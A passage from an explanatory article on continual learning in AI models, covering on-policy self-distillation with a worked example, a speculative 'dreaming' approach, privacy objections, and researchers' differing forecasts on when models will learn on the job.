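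Patel had not seen any product whose weights learn different things for different users. Separate weights would be expensive to run, because companies save money by processing many customers' requests together on the same weights. Small add-ons to shared weights would reduce that cost, but each would still have to learn from one customer's data.

On-policy self-distillation is one proposed way around the shortage. It uses the model's quick learning within a session to train its slower-learning weights. Suppose an agent has learned during a long session that a company sends large invoices to Priya, not to the finance office. The method then works as follows:

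1. The developer sets up two copies of the model with the same weights. The *teacher* still has everything from the session in view, and the *student* does not.
2. The student attempts a task from the job, such as forwarding an invoice.
3. For each token the student writes, the developer compares the probability that each copy gave it.
4. Training adjusts the student's weights so that its probabilities move closer to the teacher's.

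A simple measure of the correction for each token is

$$\log \frac{p_{\text{teacher}}}{p_{\text{student}}}$$

If the student gives "finance" a probability of 90 percent and the teacher gives it 2 percent, the value is about −3.8, and training makes that word much less likely in this situation. When both copies give a word the same probability, the value is zero, so the rest of the student's behaviour changes little. "On-policy" means that the student learns from its own attempts, and "self-distillation" means that its teacher is the same model.

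This needs no verifier, and it gives the student feedback on every token instead of one score at the end of a long task. It also avoids training the model to recite the session. But once the student makes a mistake, the rest of its attempt builds on that mistake, and the teacher's feedback becomes much less useful. Patel thinks developers could fix this by having the teacher rewrite the attempt from the error onward. A harder problem is that the student also learns the teacher's errors. If Claudius had been trained this way after accepting the forged board resolution, the forgery could have shaped its behaviour in every later session.

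Patel describes a more speculative idea, "dreaming", in which a model would build a simulation of the job from what it had seen and practise there. He compares this to EfficientZero, a program that plays dozens of imagined games for each real move. If EfficientZero and a person each had two hours with an unfamiliar Atari game, EfficientZero would probably win. But an Atari game is far easier to simulate than an office. Dreaming would use the same kind of practice environments that companies now build before releasing a model, except that the model would build them itself for one customer.

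Lambert questions whether people should want models that learn permanently from each user. He compares them to TikTok's feed, which can infer someone's interests within minutes, and thinks a more capable system with access to private conversations would be much more dangerous. He prefers products that remember past chats without changing the model's weights, or models that learn on the user's device.

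### Whether sessions and retraining are enough

People who think these methods are enough can point to Cangjie and Brainfuck, two programming languages that models picked up well once they had a manual and a way to test their work. Developers can then retrain models on whatever many customers have in common. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, whom Mowshowitz quotes, also doubts that learning on the job is the main limit for most useful tasks. In 2025 he thought models did worse than programmers given three hours to work mostly because the models were poor agents or got confused.

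Greenblatt also disputes that training by trial and error differs in kind from how people learn. He argues that employees notice when something went well or badly and adjust, sometimes after a colleague's comment, and that a model could do the same. He thinks current models are worse than people at judging their own work and learn less from each attempt, but he considers these differences of degree and thinks models are improving at both.

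Patel's case for the opposite conclusion depends on knowledge specific to one workplace. In the earlier example, 2 percent of a job's tasks change each month. If half of the new tasks are specific to the employer, a shared monthly update can't include them, and after six months the model still lacks between 6 and 7 percent of the job's tasks. With $s = 0.8$ that falls to about 1.3 percent, but the tests that suggest such a high $s$ all supplied written documentation and quick feedback. For unwritten habits and slow feedback, $s$ could be far lower. The Kalamang results are another reason for caution, since Gemini learned much better from examples than from explanations, and a new employee often gets an explanation without examples.

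The optimists' argument is stronger for new software, while Patel's is stronger for work that depends on one organization's unwritten knowledge. Patel also points out that models now learn almost nothing from serving users, even though that is when their mistakes at real work show up. He estimates that serving users takes 30 to 50 percent of a lab's computing.

Forecasts differ on how long this will last. In 2025 Patel gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn details and preferences on the job as well as a person does. Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the *AI 2027* scenario, gave the same odds for the end of 2028, because he expected AI to speed up the required research. He imagined a clumsy version coming first, in which AI would be trained further on data from the job every week, and later every day.

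By November 2026, when he shortened his forecasts, Patel had largely accepted that view. He still said that models are less productive because they lack some learning abilities, but he thought they could become good at AI research without first learning to do every other job. He proposed measuring progress partly by how fast a model masters a video game it has never seen.

Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of the AI company Zyphra, described how such forecasts could fail. Models might become extremely good at everything people put into a benchmark or practice environment, but a gap between practice and the real world might persist and nobody might solve continual learning. Millidge thought this was unlikely because training by trial and error already improves models on some tasks they weren't trained on.
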